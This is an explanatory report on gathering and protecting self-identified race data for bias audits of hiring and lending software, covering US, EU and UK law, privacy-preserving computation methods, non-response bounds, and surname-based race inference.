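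The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) followed with a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B on July 21, 2026. The CFPB now reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering only intentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may disagree.

The law firm does not list the self-test exception among the changes, but the new reading makes the exception less certain. A self-test has to check compliance with the Act. If the Act covers only intentional discrimination, a regulator could argue that a study of unintended effects does not qualify, and that the lender had no right to ask about race. The lender could reply that a wide gap in approvals is often the first sign of intentional discrimination. Until this is settled, a lender should get legal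 advice before adding the question and should describe the study as a search for both intentional discrimination and unintended effects.

In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department argued that hiring procedures are "presumptively job-related" and that only those with "no plausible job-relatedness" can create disparate-impact liability. Former EEOC leaders replied that this contradicts Title VII and Supreme Court precedent, the law firm Husch Blackwell reports. The EEOC has adopted an enforcement plan under which it will not bring or continue disparate-impact lawsuits, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. The agency has also removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website.

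The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths threshold. Its agenda projected a final rule on the interpretive parts in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, though the change would not bind the other agencies that adopted the guidelines, according to National Law Review. A separate proposal would end the guidelines' record-keeping duties. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, dropped its references to the guidelines on July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis (2026). The threshold is still a convenient benchmark, but an auditor should check its legal status before presenting it as a government standard.

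None of this makes a voluntary question or a bias audit illegal. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither a president nor an agency can repeal it. Rejected applicants can still sue, and many states have their own laws. The political change makes it more important for the company to decide in advance what it will do about a disparity. It can make the software ignore, for every applicant, a feature that has little to do with the job. It may not add points to Black applicants' test scores, because the 1991 law also forbids adjusting scores by race.

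### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 9 of the GDPR bans companies from processing data revealing racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Another is a substantial public interest that EU or national law recognises.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, used the public-interest exception to allow bias testing in narrow circumstances. Article 10(5) let developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit, process racial and other sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But an employer that bought such a system had no permission to test it this way.

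The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as the developers and users of other AI systems and models. The EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January to keep the "strictly necessary" test, and the final text does so. It also keeps the old conditions:

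| Condition in Article 4a | What it means for an audit |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | The auditor has to explain why, for example, sending in identical résumés under different names would miss some of the bias |
| Limits on re-use, up-to-date security and pseudonymisation | Labels sit under a code instead of a name |
| Strict, documented controls on access | Only authorised auditors see the labels, and a log records each time they do |
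| No transfer to other parties and no access for them | An outside auditor may be unable to work with the labels |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | The company cannot build a permanent archive |
| Written reasons why the data was strictly necessary | The company should write them before it asks anyone |

The ban on access by other parties is hard to reconcile with independent auditing. A company could argue that an auditor working under its instructions is not another party, but the text is unclear on this point. If the company cares more about having an independent audit than about avoiding disputes over whether consent was freely given, it may prefer to ask for explicit consent and name the auditor in the request.

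Article 4a does not require anyone to answer a question about race, and it does not require most companies to test for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have to test, but the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They can use the new permission to prepare before then. A second Omnibus, on data and privacy rules, was still going through the legislature in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

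National law can add limits. In 2007, for example, France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could not be based on ethnic origin or race, though they could use facts such as birthplace or previous nationality.

The United Kingdom has a simpler rule in its Data Protection Act 2018, which lets an organisation process data on racial or ethnic origin without consent where this is necessary to review equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. The organisation may not use the data for decisions about a particular person, and it must stop processing someone's data if that person objects in writing. This rule comes closest to the statistics-only use of data that an auditor wants to borrow from the census, while still letting people refuse.

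### How privacy law keeps agencies from measuring disparities

Federal law makes it difficult for US agencies to collect race data. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, they may collect personal information only if it is relevant and necessary to their work, and generally may not share it without the person's written consent. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 requires them to seek approval and public comment before they add a question to a form. These laws follow the principle of data minimisation, collecting no more than a task requires. Gupta and colleagues argue that this creates a "privacy-bias tradeoff", in which protecting individuals' privacy leaves the government unable to see how it treats groups.

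"The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff" covers ten US federal agencies that handle many claims, such as applications for food assistance or veterans' benefits. None systematically collected demographic data that it could link to how its programmes performed. The paper also covers the plans that 25 agencies filed under a 2021 order from President Biden to assess racial disparities. Twenty-one of the plans named missing demographic data as an obstacle, but 13 offered at most a partial or generic fix. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

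Laws that protect self-identified race data can also make it harder to use in audits. The Census Bureau holds this data for most of the population, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds tax records. Title 13 protects the census answers and another law protects the tax records, so each project that links the two needs a lengthy legal review. The Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, therefore favours inferring race from names and addresses, although this is less reliable than using people's own answers.

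Fewer than a third of the farmers who received money from a $25 billion Department of Agriculture relief programme in 2018 and 2019 had reported their race. Staff assigned a race to most of the others by looking at them. A departmental rule had banned this since 2011, but the department's software still would not accept an empty field.

Privacy law or other laws blocked the collection of race and ethnicity data for some or all programmes at four of the ten agencies. Elsewhere, the data was scattered across old computer systems, money was short, or officials were afraid of what they might find. Gupta and colleagues propose keeping the Privacy Act but adding an exception that lets agencies link records to measure bias, with the labels available only to an office that plays no part in deciding claims.

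Nearly all of the 531 public responses to the 2021 order reportedly called for more data, and few raised privacy. This shows that civil rights organisations want the data, but it is weak evidence of how a farmer or a taxpayer would feel about being asked their race or ethnicity.

### The harms of collecting labels

Andrus and Villeneuve explain why someone might reasonably refuse to answer even a well-designed question. Governments increasingly ask companies for data or buy it from them. US immigration authorities, for example, have bought mobile phone location data to track undocumented immigrants. If a company stores applicants' ethnicity with their addresses, such an agency might want those records too.

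If enough people from a group share their data, software can learn patterns that identify the rest of the group, including those who refused to share theirs. Most privacy laws offer only an individual right to say no, which cannot prevent this.

News of one misuse can also make people withhold information. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed it on the app. Similarly, an employer that misuses race answers could make applicants less willing to tell other employers their race.

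The categories can also do harm. A form with too few options can leave some people feeling that the company does not recognise them. Comparing groups can also make the differences between them look natural, which Andrus and Villeneuve describe as the risk of studying race instead of racism. An auditor might find that a screening system forwards fewer Black applicants because they have more gaps between jobs. If the auditor stops there, the gaps look like a trait of Black applicants. A better auditor would check whether gaps predict how well someone does the job, and whether earlier discrimination caused them.

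Their last objection is that the company holding the labels has power over the audit. It chooses which groups to compare, which test to run and which results to publish, so it can adjust the system until it passes that test and then advertise it as fair. Applicants will then have given up some privacy to help the company's reputation. Sometimes the real problem is that the company uses such a system at all.

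Supporters of collecting this data usually reply that discrimination continues even when nobody measures it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil-rights organisations, told the government that privacy is a real concern but should not be a "red herring" that excuses agencies from collecting data. This argument is persuasive when the system will be used whether or not the data is collected, and its mistakes do serious harm.

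A company should not ask thousands of people for their race if it has no authority or intention to change its system in response to the results. Interviews with users or a small test with volunteers can also reveal bias, with much less data.

### Giving people a say in how companies use the labels

Andrus and Villeneuve suggest that the people who provide the data should help control it. In a data cooperative, they pool their data and decide together how others may use it. In a data trust, an independent trustee looks after the data and negotiates with companies on behalf of the people who provided it.

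Suppose several employers in a city use similar screening software. Applicants could give their race and ethnicity once, to a trust whose board includes applicants and civil-rights groups. Each employer would send the trust its hiring decisions with coded identifiers and get back selection rates for each group. The board would choose the categories and the tests, and could refuse to serve an employer that had ignored earlier results.

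Some American Indian tribes have set a precedent by running their own data collection. Outsiders had often defined membership by "blood quantum", the fraction of a person's ancestry that is Native. Some tribes rejected this standard and counted their members by their own rules.

Few companies will give up this much control without pressure from a law or a regulator, as Andrus and Villeneuve concede. A trust also needs money and people who understand fairness testing. If it pays people for their data, the poorest may give up the most privacy. In the EU, the ban on access by other parties could keep a company that relies on Article 4a from sharing its labels with a trust.

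A single company can start smaller by inviting a few applicants and employees from different groups to review the question, the planned test and a draft of the results. It can also write to everyone who answered to explain what it found and ask whether it may keep using their answers.

### A model consent notice

This notice is for an American employer and belongs on the confirmation page, above the race and ethnicity question. A lender relying on the self-test exception has to add the statements that Regulation B requires. A company in the EU has to name its legal basis, say who will receive the data and mention the right to complain to a regulator. The details may need to change so that every sentence is true of the company using the notice.

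> Your application is complete. The question below is optional and is not part of your application. We use software to help review applications, and we would like to know your race and/or ethnicity so that we can check whether the software treats groups differently. We will use your answer only for this check. Only our audit team can see your answer or whether you gave one; the software, recruiters and hiring managers cannot. If you choose not to answer, we will not guess. We add up the results for each group before we send out any decisions. Until then, you can change or withdraw your answer through the link in your confirmation email. If you withdraw it later, it will stay in the totals we have already calculated, but we will not use it again. We delete individual answers after two years, unless the law requires us to keep them longer. A court could order us to hand them over before we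 delete them. Every year we publish what we found and what we changed. You can send questions or complaints to the audit team at the address in your confirmation email, and the people deciding on your application will not see your message.

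## Protecting the answers while using them

An audit needs only a few totals. For the company with 500 applicants, the auditor needed the numbers of White and Black applicants and how many of each the system forwarded. The company already has the names and the decisions, so the problem is how to count by race without giving anyone a table of named people and their races. Several methods do this, and they differ in whom applicants have to trust.

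### Separate files and a linking key

The simplest arrangement uses three files. The hiring system stores names and decisions. The audit team stores the race answers, each under a random code. Someone else, such as the company's privacy officer, keeps a key listing the code for each name. When an audit is due, the key holder replaces the names in the list of decisions with codes and sends the list to the audit team, which uses the codes to match decisions to race answers and counts the decisions for each group.

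The audit team can see that the system rejected applicant 7F3K, who is Black, but not who 7F3K is. Recruiters see names and decisions, and the key holder sees names, codes and decisions, but neither sees anyone's race.

A hacker, a court or an IT administrator with access to all the company's servers could put a name to every answer by obtaining both the key and the race file. Careless details can also let someone link files without the key. If two files both record that a form arrived at 09:14:32, the time links them just as well as a code. A code computed from an email address is no safer, because anyone who knows the address and the method can compute it again.

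Destroying the key after the audit reduces the risk, but the company can then no longer find and delete one person's answer. If it has promised to honour late withdrawals, it has to keep the key as long as it keeps the answers.

### A third party that holds the labels

Applicants who distrust the company may prefer to give their answers to someone else. The company can send them from its confirmation page to a site run by an outside body, such as a university or charity. As with a data trust, the company later sends coded decisions and gets back only a selection rate for each group. The company never holds the answers, and the outside body doesn't need names.

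A dishonest company could still send a list containing one applicant's code and learn that person's race from the result. The outside body should refuse requests that cover very few people or differ from an earlier request by only a few. A data breach or court order can also expose the answers, and the outside body may hesitate to offend a company that pays its fees.

In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) developed a version for recruitment platforms in Europe, where applicants may not feel free to refuse an employer. They suggest research centres or non-profit organisations for the role, but leave open who should qualify and who should supervise them.

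### Splitting each answer in two

In their design, the outside body doesn't keep the answers either. It uses secret sharing, which splits each answer into two numbers that reveal nothing on their own. Suppose the label is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for anyone else. The outside body's site adds a random number to the label and sends the sum to the company. It keeps the negative of the random number and deletes the original answer.

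| Applicant | Label | Company's share | Outside body's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 413 | −412 |
| B | 0 | 87 | −87 |
| C | 1 | 656 | −655 |
| Total | 2 | 1,156 | −1,154 |

The company can't tell from 413 whether applicant A is Black. But if both sides add their shares and combine the totals, they get 1,156 − 1,154 = 2, the number of Black applicants among the three. If the system forwarded these three applicants, 2 is the numerator of the selection rate for Black applicants. Real systems draw the random numbers from an enormous range. They can also multiply and compare shares, which lets them handle several categories or combine race with sex.

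Applicants who decline get a dummy value that the calculation later drops. The company receives a share for everyone, so it can't tell who answered. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) describes a variant in which people answer only after the hiring process has ended, so even a leak could not affect the decision.

The company and the outside body could still recover every answer by pooling their shares, and He and colleagues assume they won't. The outside body also sees each answer briefly before splitting it. If the applicant's browser split the answer instead, nobody else would see it whole.

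The researchers tested the software on nearly 1.8 million applications at InfoJobs, a Spanish recruitment platform, which took about 46 minutes. But InfoJobs itself acted as the outside body, and the labels were ages and genders it already held. The test therefore shows that the calculation is fast enough, but not whether applicants would trust the arrangement with their ethnicity. Elsewhere, the Boston Women's Workforce Council uses similar methods to compare pay by gender and race while keeping each participant's data confidential.

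### Encrypted calculation at LinkedIn

In 2022, Andrus and Villeneuve described methods for testing fairness under privacy constraints as "still very experimental". LinkedIn now uses one such method on its live systems. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how two teams at the company calculate results together, one with data on members' race and the other, which runs the product, with data on how its software treated each member.

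1. Both teams encrypt the member numbers, each with its own secret key. The order of encryption makes no difference, so a member ends up with the same doubly encrypted number in both tables.
2. The product team encrypts the outcomes with a method that allows addition without decryption.
3. The race-data team matches the rows, deletes the member numbers and adds up the encrypted outcomes for each group.
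4. The product team decrypts the totals and calculates each group's average.

Neither team sees a member's identity, race and outcome together. The keys exist only in the computer's memory for one session, and the software deletes all data on individuals afterwards. But both teams work for LinkedIn, so members have to trust the company not to make the teams pool their data.

Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity, so most of the labels are probabilities inferred from surnames and locations. Each member counts partly towards every group. The same encryption would work with self-identified labels, where a member would count as 1 in one group and 0 in the others.

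LinkedIn found no statistically significant racial disparity in the two ranking systems it reported on. In one test it combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group, which could hide a problem affecting only one of the three. Encryption also makes mistakes hard to notice, because nobody can look at the intermediate figures. The team therefore ran its most complicated test on invented data with known answers, and the results were correct to within 0.0003. Testing and debugging cost at least ten times as much as for comparable software involving only one party, an expense few small employers could afford.

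### Apple's analysis of data on phones

Some companies can leave the labels on people's own devices. When people add a state identity card to Apple Wallet, Apple may ask them to share details such as their age range, sex and the apparent skin tone in their selfie. It compares this information with the state's decision to issue or refuse the card. The phone adds random noise before sending anything. Apple collects the data for 90 days, during which people can opt out at any time.

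*Eyes Off My Data*, a white paper by Villeneuve, Park and McCullough for the non-profit Partnership on AI, examines this approach using details that Apple supplied. In a federated analysis, the analyst sends a question to many phones, each phone works out its own reply, and the analyst sees only the combined result. There is no central table of raw answers to steal. But the replies can identify people, so Apple adds noise. Dishonest users can also send false data.

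Apple's labels do not include self-identified race, though a phone could store that answer the same way. The method suits companies whose software already runs on people's devices, whereas an employer would have to persuade applicants to install an app. The experts Villeneuve and colleagues consulted also warned that better privacy does not correct badly chosen categories.

### Scrambling each answer

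Randomised response protects people even if someone steals all the answers, because some are deliberately false. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects.

Suppose the question is "Are you Black?" Each applicant answers truthfully with probability p and otherwise picks yes or no at random. With p = 0.5, an applicant can do this by tossing a coin in private. If it lands heads, the applicant tells the truth. If it lands tails, the applicant tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails.

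If π is the true share of Black applicants, the expected share of yes answers is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)/2

The auditor knows p and observes λ, so the estimate of the true share is

π = (λ − (1 − p)/2) / p

To get selection rates, the auditor makes this correction twice, once for all applicants and once for those the system forwarded. For the company with 500 applicants and p = 0.5, the expected results are:

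| Step | All applicants | Forwarded |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 220 |
| Yes answers | 225 | 90 |
| Minus random yes answers (25% of people) | 125 | 55 |
| Truthful yes answers | 100 | 35 |
| Divided by p: estimated Black applicants | 200 | 70 |

The selection rate is 70 / 200, or 35%, for Black applicants and 150 / 300, or 50%, for White applicants, so the impact ratio is 0.70, as before. An auditor who forgot the correction would calculate rates of 90 / 225, or 40%, for Black applicants and 130 / 275, or 47%, for White applicants. The impact ratio would then be 0.85, and the system would pass the four-fifths test.

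The correction removes the error on average, but not the extra uncertainty. With true answers, the gap between the two groups had about a one in a thousand chance of arising if the system treated them alike. With scrambled answers, the chance is about one in ten, which most auditors would consider inconclusive. To get evidence as strong as before, the auditor has to multiply the number of applicants by

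λ(1 − λ) / (p²π(1 − π))

| p | Answers that are false, on average | Applicants needed if the group is 40% of the pool | Applicants needed if the group is 5% of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 500 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 790 | 1,980 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2,060 | 8,390 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 13,000 | 63,700 |

Each row gives the number of applicants needed to provide as much evidence as 500 true answers. Small groups need far more applicants because most yes answers come from people outside the group. At p = 0 the answers are pure noise. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that this gives perfect privacy but makes the data far less useful.

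A scrambled answer still reveals some information. With p = 0.5, a yes raises the probability that this applicant is Black from 40% to 67%. If applicants scramble their answer afresh for every audit, someone who collects the scrambled answers can gradually work out the true one.

One measure of the protection is how much more likely one person is to give a particular answer than another person is. With p = 0.5, a Black applicant says yes with probability 0.75 and a White applicant with probability 0.25, a ratio of 3. The natural logarithm of this ratio is called epsilon, and a smaller epsilon means better privacy.

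LinkedIn scrambles its self-identified labels much more lightly. It changes 5.26% of them to another of its six categories, which gives a ratio of about 90 and an epsilon of 4.5. Osoba and colleagues place this epsilon at the high, less private end of the range that researchers consider strong protection by itself, and they rely mainly on encryption and deletion. Even with such light scrambling, if 1% of respondents belong to a category, about half of the people recorded in it will actually belong to another.

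LinkedIn also rejected an earlier plan to store a table of scrambled answers, because the table would have permanently attached race labels to members, and some of those labels would have been deliberately false. Its software scrambles answers that the company already holds, so members still have to trust LinkedIn with their true answers. Applicants who scramble their own answers by tossing a coin at home don't need that trust, but they may find the procedure confusing.

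### Choosing an arrangement

For most employers, separate files with a linking key are enough, as long as the key holder doesn't report to the people who run the hiring system. A company that applicants have reason to distrust should pay for an outside body, and use secret sharing if it can find the expertise. Randomised response makes sense only with many thousands of applicants and fairly large groups. With 500 applicants, the noise it adds to the answers would hide the disparity.

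### Rare combinations and small cells

None of these arrangements protects people if the results are too detailed. A combined question with seven categories allows 127 combinations of answers. If the auditor also divides people by sex, month of application and ten job types, the table has 30,480 possible cells for 500 applicants. Many of the occupied cells will contain only one person. A recruiter who remembers the only woman who applied for an accounting job in March can read her race from the table, even though it contains no names.

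The usual remedy is to hide any count below a minimum, often five or ten. Hiding one count is rarely enough. Suppose a report gives a total of 500 applicants, of whom 300 are White, 120 Black and 76 Asian, and hides the number of Pacific Islanders. Anyone can subtract to find that there were four. The auditor also has to hide a second count, such as the Asian one, so that readers learn only that the two groups add up to 80.

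Comparing two reports can also reveal a person's race. If an audit counts 41 Black applicants and a second audit, run after one applicant withdrew, counts 40, anyone who knows who withdrew can tell that the person is Black. LinkedIn sets minimum population sizes and prohibits certain measurements partly for this reason.

Suppression removes the smallest groups from the published audit, and the system may treat these groups worst. An auditor can reduce the loss by pooling several years of results and by dropping the breakdown by month or job before hiding any racial group. The company can investigate the hidden figures, with access limited to the audit team.

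### The noise in the 2020 census

The Census Bureau faces the same problem on a much larger scale, because some census blocks contain only a few people. In an internal experiment, its staff used published tables from the 2010 census to reconstruct individual records, then matched them with commercial data. They correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. Critics, including the historian Steven Ruggles, replied that guessing could explain much of the reconstruction's apparent success.

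In 2010, the Bureau protected people by swapping some households' data between areas. For 2020, it adopted differential privacy, a standard that requires published results to be nearly the same whether or not they include any one person's data. Epsilon, the measure also used for randomised response, describes how close the results must be. The Bureau kept each state's total population exact but added random noise to most other counts. It then adjusted the results to remove negative numbers and make the tables add up, which tended to raise very small counts and lower large ones.

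Adding noise to totals causes much less error than scrambling each answer, but it requires someone to hold the true answers. In the example with p = 0.5, scrambling typically puts the estimate of 200 Black applicants off by about 19. Adding noise to the total could give the same protection with a typical error of about one.

The dispute over adding noise to census counts is mainly about small groups. An error of five people hardly matters in a city with 50,000 Black residents, but it changes the count of a tribal community of 20 by a quarter. Villeneuve and colleagues summarise the critics' argument that noise makes analyses less accurate, particularly for minorities. Tribal leaders feared that distorted counts would affect funding and planning. Supporters of the noise reply that members of small groups are the easiest to identify, and that the earlier method, swapping, distorted their numbers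 too, while the Bureau kept its details secret.

In 2024, the political scientist Christopher Kenny and colleagues compared the 2020 method with swapping and found them similarly accurate. The errors were generally no larger than those from other problems with the census, such as failing to count some people, but could be substantial in places with few residents. This makes it hard to argue that the 2020 method was much worse than swapping for small groups, but the figures for those groups are still unreliable. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) also lists effects on timeliness among its concerns about the new method.

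An auditor who compares applicants with the local population should use census figures for a whole county or city, not a few blocks. For the smallest groups, even a county may be too small, and statewide figures or several years of survey data will give a safer comparison.

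## Handling people who do not answer

Some people will not answer even a clear question from a company that protects their answers. LinkedIn has self-reported race for only about 6% of its US members, and the Department of Agriculture had it for fewer than a third of the farmers in its relief programme. Pymetrics had it for 40% of applicants, though it probably never asked many of the rest. In the 2020 census, by contrast, the Census Bureau had to fill in race for only 2.8% of people whose households completed the form themselves, according to the National Academies. But the law requires people to answer the census, so an auditor who relies on volunteers should expect many more gaps.

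### When missing answers distort an audit

A low response rate makes an audit less precise, but it doesn't necessarily bias the result. Suppose half of the White applicants and a tenth of the Black applicants answer. If, within each group, the system selected the same share of those who answered as of those who didn't, the estimated selection rates for both groups will be right on average. The estimates become biased when the people selected in a group are more or less likely to answer than the people rejected.

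Let s be a group's true selection rate, r₁ the share of its selected members who answer, and r₀ the share of its rejected members who answer. The auditor will observe a selection rate of

s·r₁ / (s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₀)

This equals s only if r₁ and r₀ are the same (or s is 0 or 1). In the first example, the system forwarded 150 of 300 White applicants and 70 of 200 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose 80% of White applicants answer, whether forwarded or rejected, while 80% of forwarded Black applicants answer but only 50% of rejected Black applicants do. The auditor then sees that the system forwarded 120 of 240 White applicants, still 50%, and 56 of 121 Black applicants, or 46%. The measured impact ratio rises to 0.93.

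This can happen even if the company asks before it announces any decision. An applicant who expects discrimination may skip the question and have a career history that the system scores badly. Someone who applies in a hurry may submit a weak application and close the confirmation page without reading it.

One possible remedy is to give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom answer. LinkedIn tried a version of this and rejected it. Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected results showed the correct direction of bias, but its size was hard to estimate accurately. LinkedIn would also have had to rebuild the correction for every AI system it tested.

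### How wide the range can be

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 600 give their race. The system selects 200 of the 400 in group A and 90 of the 200 in group B, for an impact ratio of 0.90. It also selects 160 of the 400 who did not answer.

The company can look for signs that people who didn't answer differ from those who did by comparing the two groups' selection rates, which doesn't require knowing anyone's race. The system selected 48% of the people who answered and 40% of those who didn't. If the groups were alike, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The people who didn't answer therefore probably differ from the rest in race, chance of selection, or both.

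The most extreme assumptions about who they are give the limits of the true impact ratio.

| Assumption about the 400 | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 200 of 400 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.90 |
| All 160 selected people are A, all 240 rejected people are B | 360 of 560 (64%) | 90 of 440 (20%) | 0.32 |
| All 160 selected people are B, all 240 rejected people are A | 200 of 640 (31%) | 250 of 360 (69%) | 2.22 |

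Neither extreme is likely, but the data do not rule out either one. Even knowing the racial mix of the missing people would leave a wide range of possible ratios. If two-thirds of them belonged to group A, as among those who answered, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.97, because the auditor would not know which of them the system had selected.

### Asking again

The best way to narrow the range is to get more answers, and the choice of whom to ask matters a great deal. Suppose the 400 people are split evenly between groups A and B, and the system selected 48% of those in group A and 32% of those in group B. The true impact ratio for all 1,000 applicants is then 0.78.

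The auditor could email all 400 people who left the question blank. If half of them reply, the auditor gains 200 answers, but the other 200 people could still be of any race or ethnicity. Or the auditor could pick 100 of the 400 at random and try harder to reach them, for example by telephone. Each person in the sample would then represent four of the 400. Drawing 40 from the 160 selected people and 60 from the 240 rejected ones keeps the sample balanced.

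| Follow-up | New answers | Possible impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.32 to 2.22 |
| Email all 400, and half reply | 200 | 0.51 to 1.33 |
| Telephone a random 100, and 80 reply | 80 | 0.57 to 1.15 |
| Telephone a random 100, and all reply | 100 | 0.66 to 0.92 |

The last two ranges include a 95% margin for sampling error. Eighty answers from a random sample are more useful than 200 from whoever responds to an email, because they leave far fewer people unaccounted for.

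The auditor should contact only people who skipped the question or never saw it, not those who ticked "I prefer not to answer". The people who declined stay in the calculation as unknowns, so the range will not narrow to a single value. The follow-up must finish before the company announces its decisions. Otherwise, rejected applicants may refuse to answer because they were rejected, which would introduce the bias the follow-up was meant to remove.

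### How the census fills its gaps

Sending enumerators to households that do not reply, or to their neighbours, works better for counting people than for learning their race. The National Academies report the share of people whose race the Census Bureau had to fill in, excluding those it knew nothing about except that they existed.

| How the Bureau got the response | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The household completed the form | 4.2% | 2.8% |
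| An enumerator collected it | 3.7% | 29.0% |
| The person lived in group quarters, such as a prison or student residence | 19.0% | 32.9% |
| Everyone | 4.1% | 9.2% |

Neighbours and other outsiders were the weakest source. In 2020 they gave no race for 41% of the people they described, up from 15% in 2010. An auditor who asks a recruiter or former manager for an applicant's race should expect similar gaps, as well as a problem with consent.

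When a person's race is missing, the Bureau first tries to fill it in from a race the person wrote in the space for Hispanic origin, an answer they gave in an earlier census or survey, or the race of someone else in the household. As a last resort, it copies a neighbour's answer, a method called hot-deck imputation. Among the people enumerators counted in 2020, the Bureau took race from a neighbour for 14% and from those other sources for 15%.

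A company can copy the first part of this procedure. If someone answered the same question on an application last year, the company can reuse that answer, provided it said it would and the person has not declined since.

Hot-deck imputation is less suitable for an audit. It helps the Bureau estimate how many people of each race live in an area, because neighbours are often of the same race. An auditor wants to know how race relates to the system's decisions, and copied labels add no information about that. In the example with 1,000 applicants, if the auditor copies each missing label from a random respondent, the impact ratio is about 0.93, closer to equality than the original 0.90, because the copied labels are unrelated to who was selected. If the auditor copies only from respondents with the same decision, the ratio is 0.89, which repeats the pattern among those who answered. Both methods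 fill in every blank, so a reader could easily mistake the table for complete data.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, uses facts about the missing people themselves. It starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each race, then adjusts this for where the person lives. By Bayes' rule,

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race, surname) / P(place | surname)

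No table gives the share of, say, Black people named Jackson who live in a particular neighbourhood. BISG therefore assumes that among people of the same race, surname and place are unrelated, so that P(place | race, surname) is simply P(place | race). The denominator is the same for every race, which leaves

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The auditor calculates the product for each race and divides by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

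Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black. A person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood with 2,000 White and 2,000 Black residents, in a country with 200 million White and 40 million Black people.

| Step | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| P(race given surname) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| P(place given race) | 2,000 / 200 million = 0.00001 | 2,000 / 40 million = 0.00005 |
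| Product | 0.000006 | 0.00002 |
| Probability | 23% | 77% |

Although the neighbourhood is evenly split, living there raises the probability that this person is Black from 40% to 77%, because a randomly chosen Black person is five times as likely to live there as a randomly chosen White person. An auditor who used the neighbourhood's racial mix in place of P(place | race) would wrongly leave the probability at 40%.

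An extension adds first names, which identify Black people better than surnames do. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains that this method assumes first name, surname and place are all unrelated among people of the same race. This is rarely quite true. The tables count both Vietnamese and Indian Americans as Asian, but the two groups have different surnames and often live in different places.

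### Whom the inference gets wrong

BISG misclassified 15.1% of voters in a test on Florida's voter file, according to *STRATA* (2025), which presents a competing model. It missed 99% of the people in the "Other" category and often misclassified members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. The second error could seriously distort an audit of lending, because these are the members of minority groups most likely to get a loan.

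People of several races are also hard to identify. Hardly any surname or neighbourhood has a multiracial majority, so BISG almost never gives "multiple races" as the most likely answer. In 2014, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau compared BISG with mortgage applicants' self-reported race and ethnicity, and found that it performed much worse for multiracial and American Indian applicants than for the larger groups. Even a correct "multiple races" result would not show which races a person has. The usual tables also count Middle Eastern and North African people as White, so BISG cannot identify them when they skip the combined question.

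The probabilities can still be accurate for a large population. If 100 people each have a 77% chance of being Black, labelling all of them Black produces about 23 errors, but adding up the probabilities gives the right total of 77. An auditor should therefore never turn the probabilities into a label for each person.

### Why assigning the likeliest race misleads

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that assigning each person their most likely race can distort the measured disparity even when every probability is correct. They were trying to explain why BISG seemed to exaggerate disparities in later tests, after US regulators had used it to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company.

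In their example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. An auditor who knows only where people live will assign everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B. If a lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 percentage points. The auditor counts the 30 approved applicants from B as A and the 30 rejected applicants from A as B, and so finds a gap of 100 points.

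Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly towards every group. A resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B. The table compares the two methods under this lending policy, another of their examples and a third policy that favours group A.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Likeliest race | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike: approves all in the rich area, none in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
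| Favours B: approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich area, 20% and 30% in the poor one | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours A: approves 80% of A and 60% of B in the rich area, 40% and 20% in the poor one | 36 | 48 | 19 |

Weighting gives the right answer if people with the same surname and address have the same chance of approval whatever their race. It understates the approval gap when the lender prefers members of group A to their neighbours from group B. This is a problem for an auditor because treating neighbours differently by race is the clearest case of discrimination.

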